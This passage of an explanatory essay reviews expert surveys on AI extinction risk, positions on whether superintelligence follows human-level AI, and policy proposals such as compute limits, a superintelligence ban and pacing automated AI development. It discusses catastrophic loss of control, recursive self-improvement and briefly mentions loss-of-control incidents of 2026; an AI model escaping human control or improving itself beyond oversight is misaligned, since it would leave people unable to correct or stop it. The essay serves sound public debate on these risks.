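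The phrase "future AI advances" covers everything from slightly better chatbots to superintelligence. A respondent who answered 5% might think that human-level AI is harmless and superintelligence fairly dangerous, or that most of the danger comes earlier. The survey therefore shows that many researchers take the risk seriously, but little about whether they think it grows as AI becomes more capable.

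The researchers who answered may also differ from those who didn't. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers, and roughly 14% took part. Half of those who answered the extinction question gave a probability of at least 5%. If the same were true of all participants, the share of everyone invited who would give at least 5% could range from 7%, if no nonparticipants would, to 93%, if all of them would. Neither extreme is plausible, but the response rate alone doesn't narrow the range much.

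Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the survey's questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objected that many questions assume the perspective of people who already worry about existential risk. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the survey asked about extinction or similar outcomes in four ways, and that the median answer was 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on the wording of one question, but it only partly answers Dietterich, because all four questions invite people to think about catastrophe.

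A team at University College London asked more than 4,000 researchers an open-ended question about what worried them most. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* concludes that they mostly are not. The two surveys are compatible, because someone can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about disinformation, particularly if they expect it to affect them this year.

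Few surveys have asked how soon superhuman AI would follow human-level AI. AI Impacts did in 2022, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would be vastly better than people at all professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 60% chance within thirty years. The respondents answered before ChatGPT came out. The question also counted vastly cheaper machines as vastly better, so respondents might have been predicting cheap human-level labour rather than superintelligence.

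Estimates of when human-level AI will arrive also depend on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that researchers' median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. When the question was about the full automation of labour instead, the median answer differed by more than 69 years. Since a system that can do every job well should soon be able to automate all labour, many respondents probably had different obstacles in mind for the two questions.

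More recent work follows the same people over time. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, other experts and members of the public. In an early survey, experts estimated what share of the panel would eventually choose very rapid progress as the best description of events by 2030, meaning progress fast enough for AI to do years of research in days or weeks. The average expert answered 23%. This looked like a 23% chance of such progress, but an expert who was certain that progress would be moderate could still answer 23% if they expected their colleagues to disagree about what had happened. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, changed its report after critics pointed this out, according to a comment on its *Introducing LEAP* (2025).

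Small or self-selected groups can give very different answers. Before the Harvard event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the audience gave an average probability of 50.5%, three times the researchers' mean. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, which polled 59 people, complained that the organisers had invited many who already shared their outlook and had given them memos to read beforehand.

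Opinion about policy may have shifted more than opinion about probabilities. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. That majority could include both people who fear superintelligence and people who only want fewer cyberattacks.

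### Four positions on the step

Some researchers have been much more specific than the surveys. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. Common Dreams reported that Evan Hubinger, an alignment science lead at the company, put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 10% but judged the risk from present models to be low. Alex Turner, who worked on the theorem about keeping options open and left Google DeepMind in June, also said Coxon was right.

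Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that month, saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes him on the need for better alignment before anyone builds superintelligence.

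| Position | Who holds it | In their words |
|---|---|---|
| The case grows stronger with ability | Evan Hubinger | "the risk from present models is low", but "AI could kill all humans" |
| Human-level AI is already enough | Holden Karnofsky | "AI could defeat all of us combined" |
| Superintelligence poses a separate problem | Paul Christiano | it needs "more robust alignment" |
| The step fails | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | AI is a "normal technology" |

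The first three positions are compatible, and Christiano could probably accept all of them. Critics who think the step fails give different reasons, and refuting one would not refute the others. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superior intelligence brings that much power, Thorstad doubts that growth would be explosive, and Müller and Cannon think the word "intelligence" changes meaning during the argument.

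AI insiders now share the concern about recursive improvement. Chan and colleagues include the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. Olson (2026), in *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, summarises their message as a warning that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion. People from rival companies put their names to it, which is some evidence that it is more than one company's marketing.

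### Where policy draws the line

A law or treaty against superintelligence has to say what it forbids, ideally in terms that someone can check before the system exists. The main proposals draw the line in different places:

| Proposal | Where it draws the line |
|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | AI that significantly outperforms everyone at essentially all cognitive tasks |
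| International agreement, November 2025 | The scale of AI training, and research that leads towards superintelligence |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Automated AI development |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits |
| Dario Amodei's proposal, November 2026 | The use of a much stronger model to build the next one |

The Statement on Superintelligence, organised by the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and strong public support for building it. The prohibition would not cover human-level AI. That makes sense if the danger begins with superintelligence, but much less if human-level systems could quickly build one, because a developer might then pass the threshold before anyone had determined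 where it was.

The consensus condition could also take a long time to meet. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) recommends surveying experts in the United States and China about AI's risks and how to address them, but expects that their answers would currently conflict, with no clear majority. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says there is broad consensus that misaligned AI poses a significant threat of catastrophe. It bases this partly on the 2023 survey, in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform people at all tasks. The other 62% gave a lower chance, so whether this is a consensus depends on how small a risk of extinction still counts as significant.

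That proposed agreement would stop countries well before superintelligence by limiting the computing power they may use to train a system. Computing power is much easier to measure than intelligence, but a fixed limit becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, then after three years the same amount of computing power will achieve what would have taken 27 times as much at the start. The agreement's limits on research partly address this by slowing the discovery of better algorithms, though inspectors would find it harder to detect new ideas than data centres.

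*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, focuses on the process that could lead to superintelligence. It calls on the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, and warns that AI abilities could advance beyond people's capacity to understand or control the systems. It does not call for a slowdown yet. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that the AI Futures Project has proposed a delay until 2040.

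The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would outlaw superintelligence and also systems that show precursor traits listed in the bill. The magazine Reason objected in November that this would criminalise today's AI. Traits that appear early enough to serve as a warning will also appear in systems that are not dangerous, but if the list is limited to traits found only in dangerous systems, the warning may come too late.

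In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build its successor. He avoids defining superintelligence. If each generation would otherwise take a year, the wait would extend that to 14 or 15 months, a barely noticeable delay. If recursive improvement had cut the time to one month, the wait would extend it to three or four. The rule therefore slows progress most when progress is fastest, if regulators can agree on what "much stronger" means. But the wait would end on schedule whether or not people understood the new model, so the plan relies heavily on his separate proposal to let governments block risky training.

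These proposals reach officials who already have mixed feelings about the AI race. In a survey of national security professionals reported in the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61% put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above their own threshold for continuing to push for US leadership in AI. The survey closed before the loss-of-control incidents of 2026.

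### Criticism of the debate itself

Some critics think discussion of superintelligence is unscientific because nobody can run an experiment on a system that does not exist. Experts also have no track record of predicting AGI, so it is hard to know whose forecasts to trust. But parts of the debate involve predictions that events can test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations settled the question in September 2026.

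That result is evidence against the view that progress in mathematics would be slow, but it doesn't show what a superintelligence would want. The critics have a better case on that question, because the crucial prediction is about how a system would behave once it could win against humans, which is hard to test in advance. But people who think superintelligence would be safe face the same difficulty. If neither side can test its claim, the lack of a test is no reason to assume that the risk is low.

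A related complaint is that the concept of superintelligence is too vague to support any conclusion. Shengjia Zhao, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, wrote that frontier labs are very close to AI that exceeds "even the best people on almost every metric of intelligence". Such a system would nearly be a superintelligence by Morris and colleagues' definition, but it could still fall far short of Genewein and colleagues' definition, which requires outperforming tens of thousands of experts working together. Two people who agree on every fact about a system could therefore disagree about whether a law against superintelligence covers it.

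This vagueness is a serious problem for lawyers. It matters less for the risk argument, because one can name the abilities the argument requires instead of using the word, as Carlsmith does. Vagueness also doesn't seem to cause most of the disagreement between experts. Definitions account for only about 4% of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found on existential risk. That figure may be too low, because speakers left about 40% of their definitional premises unstated, and a model may miss cases where two people use the same word differently. Still, the share would have to be many times larger to rival that of disagreements about cause and effect.

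Others object that talk of superintelligence diverts attention from harm that AI is already doing, such as spreading misinformation or displacing workers. The podcast evidence about how people divide their attention is mildly reassuring, since existential risk was one of the most common topics but only about 11% of the guests' conclusions concerned it. A podcast can cover many subjects, but a legislature may pass only one AI law in a year. If that law deals only with superintelligence, it won't help people who lose their jobs to current systems.

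The strength of the objection depends on the level of AI a policy addresses. Measures against dangerous human-level systems, such as outside testing and prompt reporting of incidents, would also expose many of the faults that harm people now. A ban that applies only to superintelligence does almost nothing about present harms, so its supporters have to argue that the future danger alone is large enough to justify the effort.
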